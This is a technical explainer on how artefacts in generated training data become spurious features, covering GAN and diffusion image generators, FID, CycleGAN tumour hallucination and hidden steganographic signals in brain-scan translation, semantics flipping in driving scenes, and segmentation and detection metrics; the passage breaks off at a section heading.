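# Synthetic Training Data Artefacts and the Spurious Features Models Learn from Them

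## Generated training data and spurious features

Synthetic data consists of training examples that a model produced or altered, rather than examples recorded from the world. It includes generated portraits of people who do not exist, predicted protein structures, machine translations and a chatbot's answers to maths problems. The model that makes the data is called the generator. Engineers train a second model, called the downstream model, on the generated examples, alone or mixed with real ones, and judge it by a target metric such as accuracy.

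Training on generated data often works. Its characteristic failure starts with an artefact, which is a property of the data that comes from the generator rather than the thing depicted. If the artefact appears more often with one label than another, the downstream model can learn it instead of the intended feature. The artefact is then a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. The target metric may well rise while the model learns it.

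### Why people generate training data

People generate training data mostly because real examples are scarce or expensive. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues needed pictures of injuries for a robot that sorts casualties after a disaster (*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, 2026). They typically got 8 to 16 usable images from four hours of setting up manikins and make-up wounds. Each generator they ran on their own hardware produced at least 2,000 images per class in under 48 hours on a single graphics processor.

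Sometimes only one class is scarce. In *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise genetic disorders from photographs of faces. They had 312 training photographs for Cornelia de Lange syndrome but only 41 for 22q11.2 deletion syndrome.

Privacy is another motive, since a hospital that cannot share patient records may hope to share synthetic ones. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that this approach has a hard limit, because if enough statistical questions can be answered accurately from a synthetic dataset, an attacker can reconstruct the real records behind it. Sometimes developers have real examples but lack good labels. Pictures from the web come with short, noisy captions, so developers of image generators have used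 a captioning model to write fuller ones, which pairs real pictures with synthetic text.

### The pipeline

Kulynych and colleagues write the procedure down formally. A developer holds a base dataset $S_{\text{base}}$, drawn from some distribution $P$. A generator built from a source $S_{\text{aug}}$ produces the synthetic set. Training on the base data alone gives a model $\theta_{\text{base}}$, and training on both gives $\theta_{\text{aug}}$. The model will work on a target distribution $Q$, such as the patients of another hospital, where its expected error is $L_Q$. The synthetic data have helped if

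$$L_Q(\theta_{\text{aug}}) < L_Q(\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

How much $S_{\text{aug}}$ helps depends a good deal on what data its generator was trained on. A generator trained only on the base data adds no information about $Q$ that the developer lacked, though its output may smooth the classifier's decision boundaries. In the studies that Kulynych and colleagues cite, this kind of augmentation did at most modestly better than repeating the rare examples. A generator trained on outside data can add new information.

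Checking the inequality requires real, labelled examples from $Q$. A test set from $P$ cannot replace them when the two distributions differ, and developers often use a generator because they have too little data from $Q$.

Generated training data can improve accuracy on real test data. *MorphGen* (2025) describes a generator of cell microscopy images and tests whether its images help a classifier sort cells into ten classes by how researchers had treated them. On real test images, a classifier trained on real images reached 67.7% accuracy, and adding generated images to the training set raised this to 71.2%. Training on generated images alone gave 54%, which is well above chance but well below the result from real images.

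### GANs, diffusion models and FID

Two families of image generator come up often. The first, the generative adversarial network (GAN), was introduced by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014 and trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. It doesn't check whether a generated image accurately depicts anything, only whether the discriminator mistakes it for a real one.

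A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise that its developers have added to real images in many small steps. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a text prompt or a class label.

Both methods are forms of distribution matching: the aim is that the outputs, taken together, resemble a target collection. The usual yardstick for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, researchers run a standard image classifier called Inception over the real and the generated images, take a vector of internal activations for each image, and summarise each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its vectors. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

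$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID means the generated images are closer to the real ones. The formula compares two sets of points and does not use their labels, so swapping half the labels in the generated set would not change the FID. A generator that merely copied its training images would score very well.

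Zhang and colleagues, who used a related distance computed with a different network, found that synthetic sets closer to the real images tended to bring larger gains. But in *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026), choosing synthetic scans for how typical they looked in feature space did not ensure that they helped a random forest that used fixed Inception features.

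### Kinds of artefact

A hallucinated structure looks like a real object or feature but has no counterpart in the source or in reality. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of generated photographs of the back of the eye that show several optic discs. A real eye has only one optic disc, which is where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

Unmatched structure is content that disagrees with the accompanying label, source or problem. For example, someone might ask a generator for a head wound, get an image of an unhurt head and label it "head wound", even though every object in the image is possible. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, on their casualty photographs. The generated images were varied but often did not fit the injury scenes they were meant to show.

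A generator trace is a low-level statistical mark that distinguishes generated data from real data. Many traces are invisible, but some generators leave a visible checkerboard pattern in images of tissue slides.

Granstedt and colleagues, of the US Food and Drug Administration, reserve "hallucination" for errors plausible enough to fool the viewer, and they accept that this depends on who is looking. The distinction matters less for a downstream model, because a network can learn pixel statistics that no radiologist would notice. Granstedt and colleagues also warn that giving the generator a label helps prevent errors only in features tied to that label. For example, a generator can produce a mammogram with the requested breast type but invent something elsewhere in the image.

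An artefact spread evenly over all classes doesn't help a classifier tell them apart, but adding generated examples to rare classes tends to spread it unevenly. At the largest setting Liao and colleagues tried, 77% of the training faces for 22q11.2 deletion syndrome were generated, against 37% for Cornelia de Lange syndrome. Traces of the generator are therefore weak evidence for 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, the rarer class. It is unknown whether their classifiers used these traces.

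### A rule that is right 95% of the time

In a hypothetical dataset, a developer adds 900 generated images to a rare class that has 100 real ones, while a common class has 1,000 images, all real. A classifier that assigns every image with a generator trace to the rare class, and every other image to the common class, would be right on 1,900 of the 2,000 images. It would be wrong only on the 100 real images of the rare class.

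| Images | Rare class found | Common class right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 900 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 95% |
| Held-out fifth of the pool, same mix | 180 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 95% |
| Real images only | 0 of 100 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 91% |

Testing on the held-out images does not reveal the problem, because they come from the same pool. Even on real images, the rule's accuracy looks respectable because most of them belong to the common class. The rule finds none of the rare cases, and only measuring the share found would reveal this. A model that recognised the rare condition itself and was right on 93% of the pool would score two points below this rule, so a developer who chose by score would discard the better model.

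### Why networks take the easy feature

A real network may well learn such a rule. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) treat many failures of deep learning as symptoms of one underlying problem, which they call shortcut learning.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard networks trained on these images reached 100% accuracy by relying only on the digit. Shuffling the vehicles between images had no effect, while shuffling the digits disrupted their predictions. One of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so it could learn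 the harder feature.

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues is very close to the invented case. They made artificial data in which one simple coordinate predicted the label 95% of the time and many complicated ones predicted it perfectly. A coordinate is simpler, in their sense, if its best decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces. Small networks trained on the complicated coordinates alone reached 100% accuracy. With the simple coordinate included, the same networks reached only about 94% to 95%, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers scrambled that coordinate. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds beyond constructed datasets.

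Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when the easy feature wins. They treat learning as compression. A rule $p$ has a fixed cost $L(p)$, the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, plus a running cost for every label that the rule leaves uncertain:

$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\right],$$

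where $N$ is the number of training examples. The ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest total.

In the invented case, this formula assigns no bits to the label of an image with a trace, because that label is certain. Of the 1,100 images without a trace, 100 show the rare condition, so each label takes 0.44 bits on average, or about 483 bits in all. A rule that recognised the rare condition perfectly would save those 483 bits, but it would give a shorter total only if describing it took less than 483 bits more than describing the trace. That seems unlikely for a subtle sign in a medical image. Ten times as many images in the same proportions would raise the saving to about 4,830 bits, so the better rule could take more bits to describe and still give the shorter total.

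More data therefore fixes the problem only when the real sign predicts the label better than the trace does. If the rare condition is hard to recognise even in principle, the trace adds information that the real sign lacks, and a larger dataset pushes the learner towards using both. Marty and colleagues saw both outcomes in tests on coloured digits with small watermarks. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features closely tracked their theory's predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt change. The theory also assumes features that separate more cleanly than those of real images usually do.

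An easy feature can be part of the scene rather than a trace of the generator. Zhang and colleagues hand-picked about 50 convincing generated images per method and tested classifiers on them that had been trained on real photographs and distorted copies of those photographs. The classifiers' recall (the share of true cases found) was 11% to 45% higher than on matched real photographs. Many of the generated images showed wounds that were too clean, in good light and from a helpful angle. Training on such images would mostly reinforce what a classifier can already do.

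### How a metric can rise while something is wrong

Adding generated data can raise a model's average accuracy on real test data while lowering its accuracy on a subgroup. When Liao and colleagues added half of their generated faces to the training data, the mean accuracy of one model, GestaltMatcher-Arc, rose from 89.19% to 90.20% on real photographs, but its accuracy on Rubinstein-Taybi syndrome fell by 4.8 points. Overall accuracy weights each image equally, so that syndrome, with 35 of the 558 test images, affected it less than Cornelia de Lange syndrome, with 135. However, the loss amounts to fewer than two photographs per training run, and the gain of about one point is smaller than its spread across three runs. Liao and colleagues could not say whether flaws in the generated faces caused the loss.

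When the test set carries the same artefact as the training set, as in the table above, the whole score is suspect for every class. Mixing real and generated images before splitting off the test set is enough to cause this. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* describes the risk that a classifier learns signals of the source instead of the tumour, and predicts that this risk grows with the share of synthetic images. Other researchers have deliberately correlated source with class, in product-security labels and heart scans, and their classifiers learned the generator's traces.

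Even when the test data is sound and no subgroup does worse, a score may rise for a reason other than the one assumed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that where StyleGAN2, the GAN they tested, scored well, it may have been duplicating images. In one injury class, 3.1% of its images were closer to a training photograph than 99% of real photographs are to their nearest neighbour. They are also wary of a high score from OpenAI's image generator on severe bleeding, 82.5% recall averaged over the two classes, which they attribute to exaggerated wounds. When they trained a different classifier end to end, the same generator scored 15.2 points below AugMix, a method that only distorts and blends copies of real images.

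The second model in the study of faces, GestaltMML, takes clinical notes as input alongside the photograph. Its accuracy rose from 68.82% to 74.31% when all the generated faces were added to the training data. But the number of passes through the data stayed fixed, so the larger training set also meant roughly two-thirds more training steps. The generated faces also had no clinical notes, which cut the share of training pairs with notes from 50% to 30%. Liao and colleagues recommend comparisons with equal training budgets, and with the text varied separately, to measure how much of the gain comes from the faces themselves.

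## Brain scans: image translation that adds or removes tumours

Some generators start from a real image instead of random numbers. An image translator turns one kind of picture into another kind of the same subject, for example a magnetic resonance (MRI) scan into a CT scan. MRI produces several kinds of picture, depending on the scanner's settings. T1 scans show the anatomy clearly, while FLAIR scans make the swelling around a tumour stand out. If a patient has only a FLAIR scan, a translator can generate an artificial T1 scan.

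In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), Cohen, Luck and Honari trained one translator with T1 scans of healthy brains only, and it erased tumours from the FLAIR scans it translated. They trained another with T1 scans of tumours only, and it drew tumours into healthy brains. The added tumours are hallucinated structure, and the erased ones are unmatched structure. Both errors follow from the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

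### Why matching a healthy collection erases tumours

Let $a$ be a source scan, $b$ a real scan of the target kind and $f$ the translator. In adversarial training the discriminator $D$ gives each image a probability of being real. Training adjusts $D$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_b[\log D(b)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\log(1 - D(f(a)))]$$

and adjusts $f$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_a[-\log D(f(a))].$$

The discriminator therefore acts as a learned reward for the translator. As in any GAN, neither formula measures what the image depicts, so $f(a)$ may not show the same brain as $a$.

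For any given translator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_b(x)}{p_b(x) + p_f(x)},$$

where $p_b(x)$ is how often an image like $x$ occurs among the real target scans and $p_f(x)$ is how often it occurs among the translator's outputs. In theory, training ends when the two frequencies match and $D^*$ equals ½ for every image. Reaching that point in practice is still an open research problem, as Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues note in *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* (2022).

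Suppose half the source patients have tumours and none of the target scans shows one. An accurate translator would put tumours in half its outputs. For those images $p_b$ is zero, so $D^*$ is zero and the loss $-\log D^*$ is infinite. The translator can avoid this penalty only by leaving the tumours out. A real discriminator is imperfect, so its penalty is finite, but it still favours removing the tumours.

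Training still favours erasing tumours when the target collection contains a few, but less strongly. If 10% of the target scans and 50% of the source scans show a tumour, and the discriminator's output depends only on whether a tumour is present, it would give an accurate translator's tumour images a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and its healthy images 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. The translator's losses are 1.79 and 0.44, so erasing a tumour lowers its loss. This remains true until only 10% of the outputs show a tumour, by which time the translator has erased four tumours in five. Collections of street scenes can also differ in how often they contain each kind of object.

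Other losses tie the output to its source. CycleGAN, a widely used method, trains a second translator that goes back from the target kind to the source kind, and adds a cycle-consistency penalty for any difference between the original and the result of the round trip:

$$\mathbb{E}_a\,\lVert f_{ba}(f_{ab}(a)) - a \rVert.$$

Unlike CycleGAN, a conditional GAN needs both kinds of scan from the same patient, because its discriminator receives the source scan along with the real or translated one. Its translator minimises $\mathbb{E}_a[-\log D(f(a), a)]$, so an output can be penalised for lacking a tumour that appears in the source. Cohen and colleagues argue that the discriminator may still use too much or too little of its capacity on tumours, depending on how common they are in training.

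The L1 loss does without a discriminator. It compares each translation with the patient's real target scan, pixel by pixel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)}\,\lVert f(a) - b \rVert_1.$$

Here the translator has no collection to match. It can still fail on something that never appeared in training.

### Thirty-three translators

To measure the effect, Cohen and colleagues used simulated brain scans from BRATS2013, a dataset for testing software that finds tumours. Each FLAIR image came with its true T1 image. They took 1,700 slices, half of them with tumours, and held out 300 for testing. With each of three losses (CycleGAN, conditional GAN and L1), they trained eleven FLAIR-to-T1 translators, raising the share of tumours in the target scans from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. In place of a doctor, a small neural network with an accuracy of only 80% then classified the translated test slices as healthy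 or diseased.

If the translators had preserved the tumours, the share of slices classified as diseased would have stayed the same across all eleven. With CycleGAN, it rose with the share of tumours in the target collection. The conditional GAN gave steadier classifications, but the pixel error of its translations varied with the tumour share. L1 shifted least and clearly failed only at 0%, when it had to translate tumours without having trained on any. At 100% it could still translate healthy slices, which Cohen and colleagues attributed to the healthy tissue around each tumour.

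The classifier is wrong on one slice in five, so it cannot reliably show whether translation added or removed a tumour in a particular brain. The trend is better evidence, because the same classifier labelled the output of all 33 translators, and a constant error rate would not make it find more tumours as the target share rose. The images also support the trend, since in some slices that the classifier labelled correctly every time, the tumour still faded at low target shares and grew at high ones.

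The ranking of the losses is less certain. CycleGAN's source scans were always half healthy, while the share of tumours in its target scans varied. The other two losses need paired scans, so their source and target scans always had the same share of tumours. Only CycleGAN was trained on mismatched collections, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its loss from that of the mismatch. Each setting also had only one translator, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

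### Why cycle consistency doesn't protect the tumour

Cycle consistency may not stop the first translator from erasing a tumour, because the translated image can still contain information about it in a form that people cannot see. The second translator can use this information to put the tumour back, so the penalty that should rise when a tumour is erased can stay low.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the photograph reconstructed from that map had the dots back in place. A map leaves out details such as roof colour and the position of trees, so many photographs fit the same map, and the original can't be reconstructed exactly unless the map contains extra information.

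Chu and colleagues located the extra information by adding noise to the generated maps. Fine-grained noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. JPEG compression destroyed the information. Smoother noise, spread over neighbouring pixels, had little effect, so most of the information was in a faint, fine-grained signal rather than in the visible map. As training went on, the researchers could make the second translator produce a photograph of their choice with smaller and smaller changes to a map.

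A FLAIR-to-T1 translator could do the same with a tumour. It could remove the tumour from the visible scan to pass the discriminator, and encode it faintly so that the return translation can restore it and keep the cycle penalty low. Cohen and colleagues cite this possibility as one reason why cycle consistency offers no guarantee, but they did not report looking for such a signal in their own scans. Any such signal would also be a generator trace in the training data of any model trained on those images.

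Even without a hidden signal, the loss cannot single out the right translation. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, considered any reversible rearrangement $\varphi$ of the source images that leaves the collection as a whole unchanged. They proved that if $f_{ab}$ and $f_{ba}$ reach zero loss, so do

$$f_{ab} \circ \varphi \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi^{-1} \circ f_{ba}.$$

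The forward translator exchanges the image for a different one before translating it, and the return translator undoes the exchange. The outputs still match the target collection, and the round trip ends at the original image. If healthy and diseased brains were equally common, a translator could in principle swap one group for the other without increasing its training loss. Balancing the two collections therefore removes the training pressure to change the number of tumours, but it doesn't ensure that the translator puts them in the right patients' scans.

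Moriakov and colleagues saw this kind of swap when they trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. The obvious solution was to leave every digit unchanged, but the network exchanged some classes, for instance turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. They also trained translators on brain scans and mirrored the outputs left to right. Mirroring raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, but for translation from T1 to FLAIR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the output is closer to the true scan, fell from 23.8 to 15.4.

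A common remedy is an identity penalty, which discourages a translator from altering an image that is already of the target kind. With this penalty, mirroring raised the loss from 0.46 to 2.31, so the loss now distinguished the two versions. But the ordinary translations hardly improved, with a ratio of 24.6. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN between very different kinds of image in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

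Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Tackling Structural Hallucination in Image Translation with Local Diffusion* that diffusion translators hallucinate when a scan contains a tumour unlike anything in their training data. This resembles the L1 translator's failure at 0%. The paper's method generates the unfamiliar region separately from the rest of the image, and reportedly cut misdiagnoses by 40% on medical data. *Unified MRI Brain Image Translation via Hierarchical Tumor Structure Comparison* (2026) adds information about tumour structure to a GAN's training, arguing that most medical translation models still ignore it.

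### Invented gallbladders and liver segmentation

Cohen and colleagues warned against showing translated scans to doctors, but wrote that they did not want to discourage the use of these losses for data augmentation. They evaluated the images but did not train a downstream model on them. An erased tumour can still do harm in augmentation if the translated scan keeps the source's "tumour" label, because the downstream model then trains on a healthy-looking brain as an example of disease. Experiments are needed to determine whether such errors outweigh the benefit of extra data.

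Pfeiffer, Funke and colleagues (2019) wanted to train a network to outline the liver in video from keyhole surgery (*Generating large labeled data sets for laparoscopic image processing tasks*). They built simple 3D scenes on a computer, where the position of every organ is known, and translated the renderings into realistic frames. They then used the outlines from the simulation as labels for the translated frames, which works only if translation leaves the organs in place.

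The translator often changed the anatomy it was meant to preserve. The simulated camera pointed at random and produced more close-ups of the liver than real surgical video contains. The discriminator penalised this surplus, so the translator added gallbladders to images that should have shown only liver. In other frames it painted fat over liver tissue. Pfeiffer and colleagues added a loss that compares the pattern of light and dark in the source and translated images, to keep bright regions bright and dark regions dark. They also added random noise to the input of each translation network to mask any hidden signal.

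They measured the downstream result with the Dice score, the usual metric for outlines. If $A$ is the predicted region and $B$ the true one, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The real test data were 196 hand-labelled frames from five patients. A network trained on the real frames of four patients and tested on the fifth had median scores between 0.42 and 0.68. A network trained only on the 100,000 translated frames scored between 0.70 and 0.76 on four of the patients and 0.13 on the other, whose liver lay mostly under ligament and fat.

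Combining sources gave the best results. On 13 operations of a different type, a network trained first on ordinary photographs and then on the real frames scored 0.25. Adding the translated frames between those two stages raised the score to 0.77, a large gain on real images, though the baseline had very little labelled data. Pfeiffer and colleagues did not trace the 0.13 to any learned feature. They also did not train a network on translations made without their two safeguards, so it is unknown how much the invented gallbladders harm performance.

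### Generated scans in tumour segmentation

The larger experiments on brain scans use generators that start from random numbers, so there is no source patient whose tumour could be erased. These experiments therefore don't directly test Cohen and colleagues' mechanism, but they show how adding generated scans to the training set affects a downstream metric.

*Brain tumor segmentation using synthetic MR images* (Akbar, Larsson and colleagues, 2024) compared four GANs and a diffusion model on two editions of BraTS, a public collection of real brain tumour scans. Each generator produced four kinds of MRI image and a map of the tumour's parts, so the labels were also synthetic and might not match the images. Akbar and colleagues then trained two networks to outline the tumours, a U-Net (a standard convolutional design) and a newer Swin transformer. They trained each network ten times per setting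 and tested it on real scans from 56 patients. The table gives the mean Dice score and its standard deviation over the ten trainings, all of which used ordinary image distortions.

| Training images | U-Net, BraTS 2020 | U-Net, BraTS 2021 | Swin, BraTS 2020 | Swin, BraTS 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.729 ± 0.004 | 0.795 ± 0.006 | 0.743 ± 0.008 | 0.756 ± 0.008 |
| Real + progressive GAN | 0.730 ± 0.008 | 0.774 ± 0.042 | 0.709 ± 0.003 | 0.754 ± 0.009 |
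| Real + StyleGAN1 | 0.707 ± 0.037 | 0.795 ± 0.006 | 0.690 ± 0.005 | 0.752 ± 0.006 |
| Real + StyleGAN2 | 0.737 ± 0.009 | 0.728 ± 0.209 | 0.702 ± 0.006 | 0.756 ± 0.006 |
| Real + StyleGAN3 | 0.698 ± 0.054 | 0.795 ± 0.014 | 0.693 ± 0.006 | 0.760 ± 0.006 |
| Real + diffusion | 0.733 ± 0.019 | 0.787 ± 0.007 | 0.694 ± 0.005 | 0.760 ± 0.006 |

(The paper prints 0.975 for the U-Net with StyleGAN1 on BraTS 2021. Its scores for the separate tumour parts average 0.795, so two digits have probably changed places.)

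On BraTS 2020, StyleGAN2 gave the best U-Net result, a gain of 0.008, which is slightly less than the spread between trainings. The gain may be real, because averaging ten trainings removes some of that noise, but it is also the best of five attempts. On BraTS 2021, the same type of generator gave the worst result, with a spread of 0.209. A single failed training could explain a spread that wide, since nine scores near 0.795 and one near 0.13 would produce almost exactly these figures. The loss from StyleGAN1 on BraTS 2020 is also smaller than its spread.

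The results were clearer for the Swin transformer on BraTS 2020. Every set of generated images lowered its Dice score by at least 0.034, several times the spread. But the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between the predicted and true outlines, improved slightly with four of the five generators. A developer who reported only that distance would have concluded that the generated images helped.

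FID did not predict these results. On BraTS 2020, StyleGAN2 had the worst FID of the five generators (84.8), but its images improved the U-Net most. The diffusion model had the best FID (15.9), and when Akbar and colleagues trained the U-Net on its images alone, the U-Net scored 0.730, as good as with real scans. This made them suspicious, and they found that the diffusion model had memorised many of its training images. Expert inspection did not help either. A neuroradiologist who sorted single slices into real and synthetic labelled 84 of 100 real slices synthetic, about the same proportion as for the generated ones.

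These scores don't measure which features the networks used, though one result is suggestive. For networks trained only on generated images, ordinary distortions raised the U-Net's mean Dice score by 16.8% on BraTS 2020, leaving out StyleGAN1, and the transformer's by 4.1%. Akbar and colleagues suggest that the distortions help a network overcome systematic differences between real and synthetic images. A U-Net that relied on generator traces would improve in this way, but so would one that had too little variety to learn from.

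### Generated scans in tumour classification

*Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* covers the simpler task of naming the tumour type. The study used twelve generators, one for each combination of class (three tumour types and no tumour) and viewing direction. Each used StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for small datasets. The study then trained classifiers on 4,896 real slices plus one or two generated slices per real slice, and tested them only on 1,000 real slices.

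The random forest's accuracy fell from 80.69% to between 79.59% and 80.32%, depending on the mix. A small convolutional network rose from 93.92% to at most 94.99%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The significant gains came from MobileViTV2, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. It trained for the same number of steps with and without generated slices, so extra training cannot explain the improvement.

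The study reports MobileViTV2's best gain as 1.02 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.54. By the calculation it describes, that gain should equal the difference between its ten-run averages, but those are 94.18% and 94.98%, only 0.80 points apart. The study also removed 104 training images that were exact copies of test images, but the dataset lacks patient identifiers, so slices from one patient may still appear in both the training and test sets and inflate every score, including the baseline.

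The study took steps against shortcut learning but did not test which features the classifiers learned. It processed real and generated slices the same way and added generated slices to each class in proportion to its real ones, so a trace of generation did not by itself indicate the class. However, each generator made slices of only one class, so marks specific to that generator could have revealed the class during training. Real test slices lack such marks, so the marks cannot explain MobileViTV2's gain, though they may have reduced it.

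To check for visible artefacts, the researchers asked GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to distinguish real slices from generated ones. Among the 899 slices whose tumour type and viewing direction it had identified correctly, its accuracy was 57.73%, compared with about 50% for guessing. This result does not rule out fainter artefacts.

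## Driving scenes: daytime photographs turned into night

Street scenes raise the same problem as brain scans, because two collections of them rarely contain the same amounts of sky, trees and traffic. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes translation as two steps, from an image to its content and then from that content to an image in the other style. Two collections have "unmatched semantics statistics" if their contents are distributed differently.

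Driving researchers often translate frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V to look like Cityscapes, a collection of real photographs taken from a car. The game frames come with a class label for every pixel. They contain more sky and less vegetation than Cityscapes. Adversarial training rewards translation models for making the two collections match, so the models turn some of the sky into trees. Jia and colleagues call this semantics flipping. The pixels that now show leaves are still labelled "sky", so they are unmatched structure.

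*Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* (2021) finds that the top of a game frame is more likely to show sky, while the top of a Cityscapes photograph is more likely to show trees. A discriminator can therefore use sky near the top of an image as evidence that the image came from the game, even if both collections contain equal numbers of trees. Many Cityscapes photographs also show a star logo on the car's bonnet, and translators add star logos to the bottom of game frames.

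### Scores that reward flipping

An accurate translation would keep the game's share of sky, so its FID against Cityscapes could not reach zero. Turning sky into trees can lower the FID. Jia and colleagues therefore rejected FID and used a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. They ran a network already trained on Cityscapes on the translated frames and compared its output with the game's labels. If the translator has turned sky into trees, the network should detect trees in areas labelled as sky.

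They reported three scores: the share of pixels classified correctly, the same share averaged over classes, and the mean intersection over union (IoU). For a predicted region $A$ and a true region $B$,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

and the mean is taken over the 19 Cityscapes classes. The researchers' own translator, SRUNIT, had the best pixel accuracy, at 67.21% against 66.33% for CycleGAN, and the best class accuracy, at 32.97% against 32.53%. But CycleGAN had the higher mean IoU, 23.84 against 22.69. IoU falls when a network assigns too many pixels to a class, which class accuracy ignores, so the scores can disagree. On this task they do not settle which translator preserves content better. SRUNIT's lead was clearer when the task was to turn Cityscapes label maps into photographs, where its mean IoU was 27.23 and the next best was 23.43.

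SRUNIT adds small random changes to the translator's internal features during training and penalises changes in the content of the output. This discourages the translator from turning one patch of sky into trees while leaving a similar patch alone. SRUNIT builds on an earlier translator, CUT, which Jia and colleagues also used to test the effect of the mismatch. They split the Cityscapes data into two groups with different content, then trained CUT on label maps from one group and photographs from the other. When they added examples from the opposite group to each side, CUT flipped less, though they judged this by eye. The additions also enlarged the training set, so better matching may not be the only cause.

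Later measurements on the game frames give some support to the worry about FID. *Unpaired Image Translation via Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Theiss, Leverett and colleagues, 2022) used the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which also compares Inception features and is lower when two collections of images are closer. The translators GcGAN and DRIT scored 12.32 and 14.69, so by this measure their output was closer to Cityscapes than that of SRUNIT, which scored 16.27, but both had lower pixel accuracy than SRUNIT.

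The two kinds of score do not always conflict. Theiss and colleagues' own translator, VSAIT, had the best KID (8.74) and by far the best mean IoU (30.89). It represents each image patch as a long vector, and the vectors for different kinds of content are almost at right angles, so turning sky into trees incurs a large penalty. Without that penalty, its mean IoU fell to 10.21.

### Limiting what the discriminator compares

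Flipping can also affect a single part of an object. *On the Role of Receptive Field in Unsupervised Sim-to-Real Image Translation* (Jaipuria, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) used 9,000 simulated images of trailers with A-frame couplers and 9,349 photographs of trailers with straight ones. The translator replaced the A-frames with straight couplers, which made the simulation's labels unusable.

They then reduced the discriminator's receptive field, the patch of the image it evaluates at once, from 46 × 46 pixels to as little as 7 × 7. A discriminator cannot penalise the shape of a coupler that is too large to fit in its patch. The translated trailers kept more of their original structure, though the smallest patches made the images less realistic. The numerical evidence is mixed. The average distance that edges moved between the source and translated images fell from 11.03 to 9.51 with one 10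 × 10 design but was almost unchanged, at 11.06, with another.

*Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* proposes a different remedy, training the discriminator on matching patches from the two collections instead of random ones. Theiss and colleagues found that this method did not put trees in the sky but did remove palm trees from game frames, probably because Cityscapes has none.

Most of these scores evaluate the translated images rather than a model trained on them. Theiss and colleagues did train segmentation networks on their translated frames. They reached a mean IoU of 45.7, compared with 44.6 for a method that has no discriminator and only swaps coarse frequency information between images, so the better translator had only a small advantage by this measure.

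### Average precision

The downstream cost is easier to see in object detection. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled box of the same class reaches a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that it finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision, or AP, summarises this trade-off for one class $c$, and mean average precision, or mAP, averages the result over all $C$ classes:

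$$\text{AP}_c = \int_0^1 p_c(r)\,dr, \qquad \text{mAP} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \text{AP}_c,$$

where $p_c(r)$ is the precision at recall $r$.

Suppose a photograph shows two traffic lights and the detector returns three boxes, which in order of confidence are correct, wrong and correct. Precision is 1 when the detector has found one light and ⅔ when it has found both, so the AP is about 0.83. If the detector had missed the second light, the AP would be 0.5. False alarms and missed objects both lower the AP, so the AP alone does not show which occurred.

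### Eleven translators tested on real nights

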